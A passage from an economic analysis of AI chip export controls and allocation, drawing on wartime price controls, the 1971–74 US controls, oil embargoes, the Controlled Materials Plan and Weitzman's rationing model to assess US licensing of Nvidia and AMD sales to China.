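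The elasticity, s, is also unlikely to stay constant. Developers need time to rewrite software and redesign clusters, so s is lower in the month after a ban than three years later. Nobody has a good estimate of s for AI chips, so the 3 used here is an illustration. The table shows how much the results depend on s.

A supplier's share of the world market can also be the wrong value for m, which should be its share of the barred buyer's own spending. According to the OECD, Nvidia had an estimated 54 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025 and Huawei had 28 per cent. At s = 3, losing Nvidia's 54 per cent would raise costs by a factor of about 1.5. Several years of controls had already helped reduce China's dependence on Nvidia, so this figure understates how much the first ban raised costs and is a better guide to how much the next one might. Smuggling further reduces the increase, because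 the buyer never completely loses the banned supplier.

Epoch AI found that chips and computing time made up 54 to 62 per cent of total spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown. If compute is 60 per cent of a company's costs and the company cannot reduce its use, a 3.2-fold rise in the cost of compute multiplies its total costs by about 2.3. An increase of that size would hurt a start-up, but a state might bear it fairly easily.

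### What economists say about coercive power

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger study how a dominant country turns this kind of dependence into influence. The country threatens to cut others off unless they make a concession, such as joining its sanctions. A target gives in only if the concession hurts it less than being cut off would, so the damage from a cut-off limits what the dominant country can demand. For example, a buyer that spends $10 billion a year on chips and would have to spend 3.2 times as much after a cut-off would need about $22 billion more to keep the same compute. Its loss is at most that amount, and it would make any concession that hurts it less than the loss.

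They find the same steep rise in power as a country nears control of the whole supply of a good, so targets can become much more secure by diversifying slightly. In the table, a buyer that spends 99 per cent of its money with one supplier cuts the damage from 10 to about 3 by moving a tenth of its spending elsewhere. Their theory also helps explain how dominance builds up. Economies of scale make the largest supplier better and cheaper, which leaves every alternative a poor substitute, and TSMC is a fair example of this.

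Coercion in this sense works best when nobody has to carry out the threat, because the target complies and keeps buying. A denial control instead cuts off supply at once, which gives the target a strong reason to find other suppliers. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement is closer to the coercive model. States could import advanced chips if an international agency certified that they regulated frontier AI properly, and would lose access if they did not. The high shares at the top of the chip supply chain probably suit that kind of bargain better than a permanent ban, at least with governments that might accept the terms.

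### Why a dominant seller may resist controls

A supplier that gives a government leverage over foreigners also has leverage over that government, and in the same model its motive to use it grows with its market share. If buyers' total spending on chips is fixed and sellers compete on price, a seller with share m earns a gross margin of 1/(s(1 − m) + m). At s = 3, that is 36 per cent for a seller with a tenth of the market and 63 per cent for one with 70 per cent. Nvidia's actual gross margin is over 70 per cent, according to the OECD. Unless another customer takes the chips, Nvidia therefore loses more than $700,000 in gross profit for every $1 million of foreign orders it loses, while a small competitive firm may lose a few hundred thousand.

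Nvidia can also afford to lobby. Its data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the three months to July 2026, about ten times AMD's in AMD's latest quarter. As the dominant firm, Nvidia gets most of the benefit of its own lobbying, so it has little reason to wait for others to pay. It probably knows more about chips and customers than the officials who write the rules, and the government cannot easily threaten to buy elsewhere.

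How strongly a firm resists controls should depend on where its profits come from. As long as advanced capacity is scarce, TSMC can fill its production lines with orders from permitted customers. A company that designs chips mainly for its own data centres loses little when a government bans selling them abroad, and may welcome a rule that holds back foreign competitors. Google was in roughly that position while it kept its TPUs for its own use, but its interests move closer to Nvidia's as it sells more of them to outsiders.

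## Spare capacity, inside and outside the controlled industry

Spare capacity is output that suppliers could add quickly without much higher unit costs. When the firms under a price ceiling have it, they can meet extra demand at the old price, which prevents shortages. But spare capacity weakens an embargo if it belongs to firms outside the embargo, since they can sell the barred buyer whatever the embargo withholds.

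### How output can grow at a frozen price

Galbraith called the interval between the 1942 ceilings and the first shortages a "period of grace". Stocks can prolong this period for longer when the shortfall in supply is smaller. A shop with three months' stock runs out after two and a half years if it receives 10 per cent less than it sells, but after six months if it receives half of what it sells.

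Falling unit costs prolonged it too. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million a month and spends $50 on labour and materials for each unit. If it makes 20,000 units a month, each costs $100. If it makes 40,000, its full capacity, each costs $75, because the fixed costs are spread over more units. At a frozen price of $100, the owner breaks even on 20,000 units and earns $1 million a month on 40,000, and so has a strong incentive to increase output. Once the factory is full, further units need overtime and old machines. If those units cost $120 each in labour and materials, nobody will make them for $100, and the price ceiling starts to cause a shortage.

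The American economy had a lot of room to expand during the Second World War. Gross national product almost doubled between 1940 and 1944, according to Phenomenal World's *Pragmatic Prices* (2022), an excerpt from a book by the economist Isabella Weber. Consumer spending rose slightly during the war, even though people bought fewer cars and less furniture, whereas John Maynard Keynes had assumed in 1940 that a country at war could not produce more for consumers. The boom shows that output can grow very fast under strict price ceilings, but not that ceilings raise output, because government orders caused it. In the First World War, when controls were looser, prices rose and production stagnated. Comparing the two wars makes strict controls look somewhat better than they were, because the country had far more idle workers in 1940 than in 1917.

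Spare capacity is rarely spread evenly. The economist Alvin Hansen expected bottlenecks to cause inflation well before full employment, with the worst one in steel. On this view, an industry has only as much spare capacity as its tightest stage. Hansen wanted the government to let prices rise where this would bring new plant into use, and to control prices and ration goods where new plant could not be added soon.

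### The disequilibrium system

Galbraith set out his "disequilibrium system" in a 1947 article. As Chirat and Clerc summarise it, the system combined direct control over who received resources, price control, and a constant excess of demand over supply. The excess meant that every factory had orders and almost anyone who wanted a job could find one. Without price control, it would have pushed prices up until demand and supply matched again at a lower level of output.

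Buyers who could not find goods at the ceiling price were left with unspent money. According to Phenomenal World, personal saving rose from about 6 per cent of national product before the war to more than 20 per cent in 1942–44. People will hold that much idle money only if they expect it to buy something later, which is probably why the system suits a war better than a long peace. The economist Martin Bronfenbrenner agreed with Galbraith that direct controls mobilise more resources, but he and Paul Samuelson both doubted that they could work for long.

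Spare capacity makes a price ceiling easier to hold, but it is not essential if the government is willing to ration goods, direct materials and restrain wages. Consumer prices rose 11.9 per cent in the year to April 1942, when the wartime economy still had some room to grow, but less than 2 per cent a year between spring 1943 and April 1945, when it had very little. Between those two periods, the government replaced selective ceilings with a general one and brought wages and farm prices under control.

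### The US controls of 1971 to 1974

President Nixon's price controls are a better test because they began in a slack economy and ended in a tight one. Bosworth and Vroman (1977), in *An Appraisal of the Wage-Price Control Program*, put unemployment at about 6 per cent when the controls began, up from 3.3 per cent in late 1968. Output had grown by only about 1 per cent a year over the previous two years.

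On August 15, 1971, the US government froze wages, prices and rents for 90 days. Phase II then let firms pass on higher costs as long as their profit margins stayed within a limit. Phase III, from January 1973, kept most of these rules but relied on firms to apply them. After a second freeze that summer, Phase IV brought back stricter rules while the government lifted controls on one industry after another. *Controls and Inflation* (Kosters and Ahalt, 1977) gives the annual inflation rate in each period.

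| Period | All consumer prices (%) | All except food (%) | Energy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| Eight months before controls | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| First freeze, August–November 1971 | 2.0 | 2.3 | −0.7 |
| Phase II, to January 1973 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Phase III, to June 1973 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 18.3 |
| Second freeze, to August 1973 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Phase IV, to April 1974 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 62.1 |
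| Eight months after controls | 12.2 | 12.2 | 3.9 |

At first the price ceilings did little to restrain prices. In December 1971, 553 industrial commodities in the wholesale price index were selling below their initial ceilings, and raising all of them to the limit would have lifted the industrial part of the index by 1.82 per cent. By April 1973 the number had fallen to 366 and the possible rise had fallen to 0.90 per cent. For metals, the possible rise had fallen from 0.74 to 0.25 per cent. Output grew by about 6 per cent in both 1972 and 1973. During the first year, the controls interfered with supply mainly in the lumber industry.

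In 1973 demand caught up with capacity in several basic industries, though officials recognised this late. A steelmaker running at full capacity under a price cap has a reason to drop its least profitable products, and some of the worst shortages were in concrete reinforcing bars, roof bolts for mines, and baling wire. Copper had three prices that autumn: 60 cents a pound from American producers under the price ceiling, 77 cents as scrap, and more than a dollar for imports. Buyers whose regular supplier sold at 60 cents took all the copper they were offered, whether or not they needed it. Export prices were exempt from the controls, so traders could also buy at the controlled price and sell abroad for more.

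The shortages then led to further shortages. Builders who feared delays ordered reinforcing bars early, which left fewer for everyone else. Steel companies bartered finished bars for scrap because the price caps applied to sales of both but not to swaps. The government could have rationed materials or restricted exports, as it had during the war, but it wanted the controls to play only a limited role and was reluctant to do either.

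Much of the inflation had other causes. Food prices rose sharply from December 1972, after a fall in world food supply, and raw farm products were exempt from control throughout. The rules on processed food stayed in force in Phase III, so the looser administration of other prices cannot explain the rise in food prices. The other causes were a weaker dollar, a boom in most industrial countries and the oil price rise in late 1973. Kosters and Ahalt call most of the evidence on distortions "fragmentary and anecdotal", and point out that firms run short of materials in any strong boom. They still regard the unusual spread of shortages in 1973 as strong evidence that the controls made them worse.

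Blinder and Newton (1981), in *The 1971-1974 Controls Program and the Price Level*, removed food and energy from the price index and estimated what would have happened without controls. Their model tracked the share of consumer prices under control each month, which fell from 91 per cent in autumn 1971 to about 12 per cent just before controls ended. They found that controls had lowered the remaining prices by 3.1 or 4.2 per cent by February 1974, depending on how they measured demand. Prices then rose quickly, and by late 1974 they were either back where they would have been without controls or about 2 per cent below. On the less favourable estimate, this catch-up added about 5 percentage points to an annual inflation rate of 12.7 per cent between February and October 1974.

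These estimates cannot show whether controls worked better in the slack years, because the model assumes that their effect did not depend on demand. Blinder and Newton tried to relax this assumption but got implausibly large results.

The controls probably did reduce inflation for a while. Bosworth and Vroman doubt that inflation was already ending in 1971 and that the slack economy explains the quiet first year. They trace half of the apparent improvement in consumer prices before the freeze to falling mortgage rates, and a broader index had slowed only from 4.9 to 4.5 per cent. The evidence is better on shortages, which were few while industry had room to expand and common once it did not.

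### The oil embargoes of 1967 and 1973

In June 1967, after war broke out between Israel and its neighbours, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Iraq, Libya and Algeria banned oil shipments to the United States, Britain and West Germany. According to Brookings' *The 1967 War and the "oil weapon"*, the market lost at most 1.5 million barrels a day. The United States raised output by about 1 million barrels a day, and Venezuela and Iran supplied the rest. Prices rose only slightly, even though the war had closed the Suez Canal and a civil war had cut Nigerian output. The embargo was over by September.

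Arab producers imposed another oil embargo in October 1973, this time against the United States and the Netherlands, and also cut output. By December the net loss was 4.4 million barrels a day, or 14 per cent of internationally traded oil. Other producers did not have enough idle wells to replace it, and the price of crude oil rose fourfold.

| Embargo | Oil lost (barrels a day) | Spare output outside the embargo | Effect on price |
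| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1956 | 2 million | More than the loss | Up 25 cents a barrel |
| 1967 | Up to 1.5 million | About 1 million in the US, the rest in Venezuela and Iran | Slight rise |
| 1973 | 4.4 million, net | Too little to fill the gap | Fourfold rise |

The 1956 figures come from *The oil weapon* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005). Most of that loss came from the closure of the Suez Canal and the sabotage of a pipeline rather than the embargo.

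Growing American demand used up the country's spare oil capacity between the last two embargoes. Wikipedia's *1973 oil crisis* puts that capacity at 4 million barrels a day in 1963 and about 1 million in 1970. In 1973, a few Arab producers owned most of the world's remaining idle wells, so who controlled the spare capacity mattered more than how much there was.

Nixon's price controls had also left American consumers more exposed to an embargo. The ceiling on domestic crude oil, meant to protect them from high prices, encouraged Americans to use more and gave companies less reason to drill, so imports rose. Resources for the Future's *Forty Years Later an Oil Crisis Retrospective* says that the controls made supply even tighter during the crisis.

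Spare capacity explains only part of the difference between 1967 and 1973. In 1967 the embargoing states did not deliberately cut production or enforce the ban, and the target countries kept receiving Arab oil. In 1973 exporters had already raised official prices by 70 per cent before the embargo began. Stocks were low, winter was coming, tankers were scarce, and nervous buyers hoarded. Oil & Gas Journal puts the fall in world oil supply at only 5 per cent. If that alone had quadrupled the price, each 1 per cent rise in price would have reduced consumption by only about 0.04 per cent, an implausibly small response even for oil.

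The 1973 embargo also failed to deny oil to the countries it named. Oil companies diverted non-Arab oil to the United States and the Netherlands and supplied its intended buyers with Arab oil instead. Resources for the Future concludes that this rerouting spared both countries any major disruption in supply. The cut in total output raised the price for every importer, but the ban on particular buyers had very little effect. Most experts also think the embargo failed to change American policy towards Israel.

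An export ban on one buyer can therefore fail even when no supplier has spare capacity, as long as outside suppliers sell enough of the good for the banned buyer to switch to them and their other customers to switch to the suppliers imposing the ban. Outside suppliers sold enough crude during the 1973 oil embargo, and crude from different suppliers was fairly interchangeable.

### How much of the chip supply has an owner already

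Few parts of the AI chip supply chain have had output to spare. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already taken all of its 2026 memory output. Micron said in December 2025 that it had agreed on prices and volumes for all the high-bandwidth memory it would make in 2026. Memory makers can switch production lines from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, but Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much silicon for the same amount of storage.

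Packaging is in a similar position, because the big AI chip designers already take nearly all of TSMC's main packaging capacity, leaving little to take from other uses. Foundry output is more flexible, since the chip designers could outbid phone makers for some of it. By Hansen's reasoning, though, extra foundry output would help little while memory and packaging are full.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Some of that growth comes from faster chips rather than more of them. Fast growth does not necessarily create spare capacity, since a factory that triples its output but sells all of it in advance has nothing left for a new customer.

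New chip plants take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. Plants in Taiwan go up faster, but if the market kept growing at its current rate, even a plant that took two years to build would open when the market was about eleven times as large as when it was ordered. Chipmakers therefore have to build on forecasts, and may end up with far too little capacity or far too much.

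Buyers already wanted more AI chips than the factories could make, so a price ceiling that lowered prices would have lengthened the queue immediately.

The shortage of outside supply helps an export ban. Like the 1967 embargo, American chip rules redirect supply without cutting the total. But non-Arab producers had a lot of oil in 1967 and 1973, both spare and already in trade, whereas Huawei's separate manufacturing chain makes only a small share of the world's AI chips. Because almost every chip comes from a company that has to obey the ban, a barred buyer cannot easily swap suppliers with a permitted one. Its remaining options are to buy or rent chips from permitted customers, or to wait for Chinese factories to expand.

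### The cost of a refused order

A shortage makes a ban cheap for a chip company to obey, and a short formula gives the cost as the shortage eases. Let p be the price, c the cost of making the chip, and k the chance that another customer buys it at the same price. Each refused order then costs the company, on average,

(1 − k)(p − c)

With a price of $30,000 and a cost of $10,000, the loss is zero when every chip has a waiting buyer (k = 1). It is $2,000 when k is 0.9 and $10,000 when k is 0.5.

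This holds only for chips that other customers want. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to sell in China under the 2023 rules. When the US government began to require a licence for it in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could not use elsewhere. For most H20s, k was close to zero even during a general shortage.

The evidence suggests that refused Chinese orders did not leave many of Nvidia's other chips unsold. The company's quarterly data-centre revenue more than doubled between April 2025 and July 2026, which would have been very unlikely if many chips had gone unsold. Some of the increase, however, may have come from China after the US government relaxed its policy in January 2026.

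A middleman's incentive to smuggle depends on the gap between what a barred buyer will pay and what a permitted buyer pays. Suppose that in a slack market a used chip sells legally for $28,000 and a barred buyer offers $40,000. The $12,000 gap has to cover the middleman's transport, bribes and risk of prison. In a shortage, the legal price might rise to $45,000 and the barred buyer's offer to $65,000, widening the gap to $20,000. But if the barred buyer can afford only $55,000, the gap shrinks to $10,000, and smuggling pays less than in the slack market even though each smuggled chip sells for more.

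The gap probably widens in most shortages, because a permitted buyer can join the queue for new chips and a barred one cannot. But a data-centre operator that is using all its chips has few to sell. The evidence that a ban costs manufacturers little during a shortage is therefore stronger than the evidence that shortages increase smuggling. On balance, the shortage of 2025 and 2026 has probably helped the American controls.

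That help may be temporary. After 1973, high prices and the loss of their Middle Eastern concessions led oil companies to develop fields in the North Sea, Alaska, Angola and Malaysia, and about ten years later the new output helped bring the price down. The exporters' real revenue had already fallen from $440 billion in 1974 to $340 billion in 1978. The AI chip industry could reach a surplus faster than the oil industry did if developers cut their spending just as new memory and packaging plants open. Obeying the ban would then become expensive for manufacturers, and middlemen would find plenty of unsold chips to buy.

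## Allocating scarce supply by priority and quota

When AI chips are scarce, officials or sellers can allocate them by ranking orders or by giving each buyer a fixed amount. The United States tried both methods on steel and other materials during the Second World War. The results suggest checking whether officials in any such scheme can count what they have promised and trace the goods to the user, and whether anything stops claims from exceeding the supply.

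### Priority ratings

American officials began by ranking orders. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how several agencies, including a joint munitions board of the Army and Navy, rated each contract. The ratings used the letters A, B and C, with ten grades for each letter, and A-1 was the highest. Manufacturers had to finish higher-rated work first.

Officials could be blamed if a contract they had rated low ran late, but they faced no penalty for rating it high, so contracts with the top rating, A-1, multiplied. Prime contractors, which dealt directly with the government, could also rate their orders to suppliers, and they tended to mark those A-1 too. An A-1 rating soon gave its holder little more than permission to look for materials. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and they later added higher ratings, up to AAA.

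Ratings could multiply like this because a rating sets an order's place in the queue without setting a quantity. Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of steel in a month and receives A-1 orders for 150. Every order is valid, and the mill cannot use the ratings to decide which 50 tons to leave out. A new top rating helps only until officials hand it out freely too. The ratings eventually stabilized, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute this to plentiful raw materials.

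The War Production Board, created in January 1942, tried to repair the system with its Production Requirements Plan. Each manufacturer reported its contracts, their ratings and its stocks of materials, and the board decided how much the manufacturer could buy and which ratings it could use. This stopped prime contractors from rating orders for raw materials, and it gave the board figures it might use to add up total demand. But the plan covered a long list of materials, including many chemicals, and the board lacked the staff and time to run it. Some of the board's own officials also opposed the plan. The board had also agreed to let the Army and Navy place munitions orders without its approval, so it was allocating materials for contracts it had little power to limit.

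### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The Controlled Materials Plan, which the board announced in November 1942, covered only steel, copper and aluminium, and gave out amounts instead of ranks. Its main architect was Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker. It worked as follows:

1. Seven "claimant agencies", among them the War Department, the Navy and the Office of Civilian Supplies, told the board how much of each metal they needed.
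2. The board compared these claims with its own estimate of what the mills would supply.
3. A committee of the board set a monthly allotment for each agency.
4. Each agency cut its programmes to fit and divided its allotment among its main contractors.
5. Each contractor received an allotment number, in effect a ration ticket, which showed the programme and the month.
6. The contractor passed the number to its subcontractors along with its orders, and so on down the chain until it reached a mill, which honoured it.
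7. The mills reported their shipments to the board. Anyone who cheated faced a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

Some manufacturers sold ordinary parts to a wide range of firms, so no single agency was responsible for them. The board gave these manufacturers their allotments directly.

The carbon steel figures for the last quarter of 1943, in millions of short tons, show how the claims shrank on the way down.

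| Agencies' stated needs | Estimated supply | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to main contractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |

The agencies asked for about 27 per cent more steel than the country could supply. They had an incentive to exaggerate because they expected the board to cut whatever they asked for. So agencies inflated their claims under this plan too, but mostly at the top, where one committee saw all the claims together and could reduce them. Further down, an agency that gave more steel to one contractor had less for the others, which had not been true of A-1 ratings.

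The board could still be fooled. The office in Dayton, Ohio, that allocated certain aluminium parts to aircraft makers appears to have kept a "double set of books". It overstated its needs and then did not cut aircraft production when the board allotted it less. The board took about two quarters to bring the stated needs and actual production into line with each other.

The board also allotted almost 9 per cent more carbon steel than it expected the mills to supply, possibly to press them to keep output up. This did little harm, because part of the entitlement disappeared at each step. Agencies passed on about 95 per cent of their carbon steel, contractors apparently ordered less than they were entitled to, and the mills shipped less than firms had ordered. Officials called this "allotment attrition", and it seems to have surprised them at first.

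### Whether the plan explains the production surge

American munitions output rose from just over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. In an influential 1951 book, Eliot Janeway credited the increase to the Controlled Materials Plan. The Army's official history and many textbooks took a similar view, as did Rockoff himself in 1984.

Annual figures, however, are too coarse to show the order of events. The plan began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, by which time monthly munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak. The economist Simon Kuznets's estimates of war output, adjusted for prices and efficiency, rise only 2.3 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also tested the monthly series for changes in trend. Growth in most series sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and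 slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. In a regression that allowed for unemployment, the plan had no statistically significant effect, although most of the estimates were positive.

The metals were also much less scarce by then. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel the following March, and production then fell because orders fell. Allotment attrition also suggests that the shortage had eased, since few firms would leave an allotment of a very scarce metal unused.

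Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that profit did more than planning to raise war production. Corporate profits after tax rose by about 40 per cent between 1939 and 1942, and firms and workers rushed into war work much as prospectors had rushed to California in 1849. Rockoff (1996), in *Price and Production Controls in World War II*, traces the surge in production to a building boom that began in 1941 and 1942, while the controllers were still developing their policies. Landon-Lane and Rockoff see the plan as a retreat from an attempt to control too much, rather than a triumph of central planning. It covered three materials, while the Production Requirements Plan had covered many, and it left most detailed decisions to agencies and contractors.

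The timing evidence is convincing about the surge in output but less conclusive about whether the plan allocated metal well, which was its job. The evidence would also be weaker if firms changed their behaviour as soon as the board announced the plan. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt this, because the board had little credibility by then and news of future rationing would have encouraged hoarding. Their strongest evidence that the plan had some benefit comes from the Maritime Commission's shipyards, which used a great deal of carbon steel. Labour productivity there rose by about 12 per cent between July 1943 and its first peak a few months later, but longer production runs probably explain most of that.

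The plan's record also does not show whether allotment numbers could have been enforced in a severe shortage. The country nearly had enough metal when they took effect, and allotments are easy to enforce when few people want more than their share.

### When rationing serves need better than price

Even a well-enforced quota may do worse than letting the price rise. In 1977 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when rationing does better, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*. He considered goods such as basic food or medical care, which a society may want to give to those who need them most, whatever their income. Officials cannot tell who needs more, so they either give everyone the same ration or sell the good at the price that clears the market. Equal rations ignore differences in need, while selling at the market price favors people with more money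 as well as those with greater need.

In his model, a buyer facing price p wants

x = A − Bλp + ε

Here A and B are constants, and ε is how much more or less than average the buyer needs. The value of an extra dollar to the buyer is λ, which is high for a poor buyer and averages 1. The ideal share is the average supply per buyer plus ε. An equal ration therefore misses the ideal by ε, while the market misses it by Bp(λ − 1), which depends only on money. Weitzman squares these errors and averages them over all buyers:

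- Equal rations: V(ε)
- Market: (Bp)² V(λ)

V is variance, a measure of how widely a quantity is spread. Rationing is the better method when the market's error is larger, which happens when needs are similar and incomes are very unequal. A higher price also favours rationing, because it makes differences in income matter more.

Suppose a government has 40 chips for four university laboratories. Two are rich (λ = 0.5) and two are poor (λ = 1.5). Each needs either 2 chips more or 2 chips fewer than the average of 10, and Bp is 8.

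| Laboratory | Ideal share | Equal ration | Market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rich, high need | 12 | 10 | 16 |
| Poor, high need | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Rich, low need | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Poor, low need | 8 | 10 | 4 |

Under the equal ration, every laboratory's allocation is 2 chips away from its ideal, so the average squared error is 4. Under the market, the gap is 4 chips and the error is 16, so rationing is better. If needs were instead 5 chips above or below the average, the error would be 25 under rationing and still 16 under the market, so the market would be better.

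Weitzman's result supports setting aside some compute for similar users with unequal budgets, such as university researchers, much more than it supports rationing the whole market. Buyers' budgets for AI chips differ enormously, which seems to favour rationing, but their needs differ enormously too. An equal share would leave a frontier developer with far too few chips and give a small laboratory more than it could run. A company's budget also partly reflects what investors think it can do with the chips, so budgets are probably a better guide to need among companies than among families buying food.

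The result also has little bearing on an export ban, which is meant to deny the barred buyer chips regardless of need. Weitzman points out that letting people sell their ration tickets makes both sides of each sale better off, even if less of the good then reaches those who need it most. Under an export quota, however, a resale can put the chip in the hands of a buyer the government wanted to keep it from.

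### How sellers choose among buyers

Within the United States, the companies that sell AI chips do most of the allocating, much as steel companies did when they divided scarce steel among known customers. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), $60.1 billion of this came from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Sales to the second group had almost tripled in a year, while sales to the largest cloud companies had risen by 71 per cent. Nvidia is evidently not filling the largest customers' orders first and leaving the remainder for everyone else.

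Nvidia also affects who can afford to order by investing in some newer cloud companies and providing guarantees for them. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that these commitments depend on conditions such as secured financing and installed computing capacity.

Conditions like these may help limit inflated orders. A buyer who expects to receive half of what it orders has the same reason to exaggerate as the claimant agencies did in 1943, and it can also place the same order with several suppliers. A seller cannot easily see what a customer has ordered elsewhere. Overestimating demand could be expensive. Nvidia's own commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear agreements for memory. If its customers have padded their orders, some of that memory will not be needed.

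Demand still looked solid in November 2026. When the US government restricted the rental of advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the restriction could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that Nvidia would lose no revenue because it had a backlog of other orders, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

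### Priority for the government and for American companies

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to fill national defence orders before any others. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) explains how a president could use this power to obtain chips for a government-owned cloud. According to Dodge, the president must first find that the chips are scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without causing real hardship in the civilian market. The law defines national defence broadly enough that the government invoked Title I over a shortage of baby formula in 2022.

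Title III lets the government buy the chips. Congress must approve purchases above $50 million, although presidents frequently waive such requirements. Congress must also renew the Act periodically, so these terms may have changed since Dodge wrote.

Funding would limit such a purchase more than the law would. Congress put $588 million into the Act's fund for 2024, which would buy fewer than 20,000 chips at $30,000 each. That sum is about half a day of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in autumn 2026.

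A few government orders of that size would be easy to count and trace, and would have little effect on the market. Priority inflation could return if many agencies could issue ratings for chips and contractors could pass those ratings on to memory and packaging suppliers. A government that wanted to ration AI chips across the whole market would probably do better to copy the Controlled Materials Plan and allot the scarcest inputs, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. The United States could not run such a plan alone, because most of that capacity is in South Korea and Taiwan.

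Some members of Congress have wanted to put American companies ahead of foreign ones. The GAIN AI Act, a bill from Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would have let US companies buy AI chips before sellers could send them to China. In December 2025, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) cited a report that Congress would leave the chip limits out of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* confirms that Congress left them out after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign with White House support. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Huang said he did not know the details of the bill when Banks reminded him of the lobbying.

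The GAIN AI Act never became law, and Banks has since moved from prioritising some buyers to blocking sales. His newer bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would for at least 18 months block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in that year's defence bill, which had not yet passed.

In practice, the two approaches might have differed less than they seem. American orders are nearly always waiting during a shortage, so a right to buy first would probably have worked as a ban on sales to China until the queue cleared. That right would also have given American companies a reason to place speculative orders to keep chips from Chinese competitors, and officials would have had to work out which orders were genuine.

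### The January 2026 policy on sales to China

A weaker version of "Americans first" is already in force. Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications for licences to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips to China case by case. To qualify for this review, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, and will not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users.

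Both promises are difficult to check. When customers are already queuing, almost any sale could delay somebody, and whether it counts as a delay depends largely on what lead time is considered normal. The rule also names foundry capacity but not high-bandwidth memory, which has been in shorter supply. An H200 for China uses memory that could have gone into a newer chip for an American buyer. The promise about delays may cover that case, but only indirectly.

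The volume cap is more precise. A company may ship to China and Macau no more than 50 per cent of the total computing performance it has shipped to American users of the same product since the product's launch. A company that has sold a million units of a chip in the United States can therefore sell up to 500,000 in China and Macau. Because the cap depends on past sales, a company cannot raise it just by asking for more. But each product has its own cap, so the total allowed grows with the number of eligible products. The rule also does not specify how to count chips that BIS has approved under one licence but the company has not yet shipped when it applies for another.

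An independent American laboratory must test every shipment before export, though it may test a sample from each batch. The test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application, but it cannot show where they will end up. To control that, BIS relies heavily on the buyer's security and screening of remote users, which leaves room for diversion.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow the sales in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra (2026). An arrangement from August 2025 had given the government 15 per cent of the revenue from such sales. In January the government imposed the new charge as an import tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States but are not intended for use there (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, 2026). Chips made in Taiwan would not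 normally pass through the United States, but the easier licensing policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse shipments from elsewhere (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). The chips therefore have to enter the country for testing, and the government can collect the tariff when they do.

The charge on a $30,000 chip is $7,500. It should make chips easier to count, because each batch passes through American customs when it enters the country and again when it leaves. But the charge does not limit the number of chips, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve more.

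### The licences and the deliveries

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China in that period, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). BIS approved 879,868 chips under 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists several of the largest approvals.

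| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent | 75,000 | About 75,000 |
| ByteDance | About 75,000 | About 75,000 |
| Didi | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |

Officials seem to have limited each buyer to 75,000 chips from each seller, because that number comes up so often. If so, a buyer could double its quota by applying through both Nvidia and AMD, as Tencent and ByteDance apparently did. Companies asked for almost four times as many chips as BIS approved, a far larger gap than the one between claims and supply for carbon steel in 1943. Some of the excess was surely real demand, but buyers who expect their requests to be cut also ask for more than they need.

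The three AMD approvals in the table total about 225,000 chips. Under the volume cap, AMD would have needed to sell about 450,000 MI325Xs to American users before it could ship them all. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it had sold that many.
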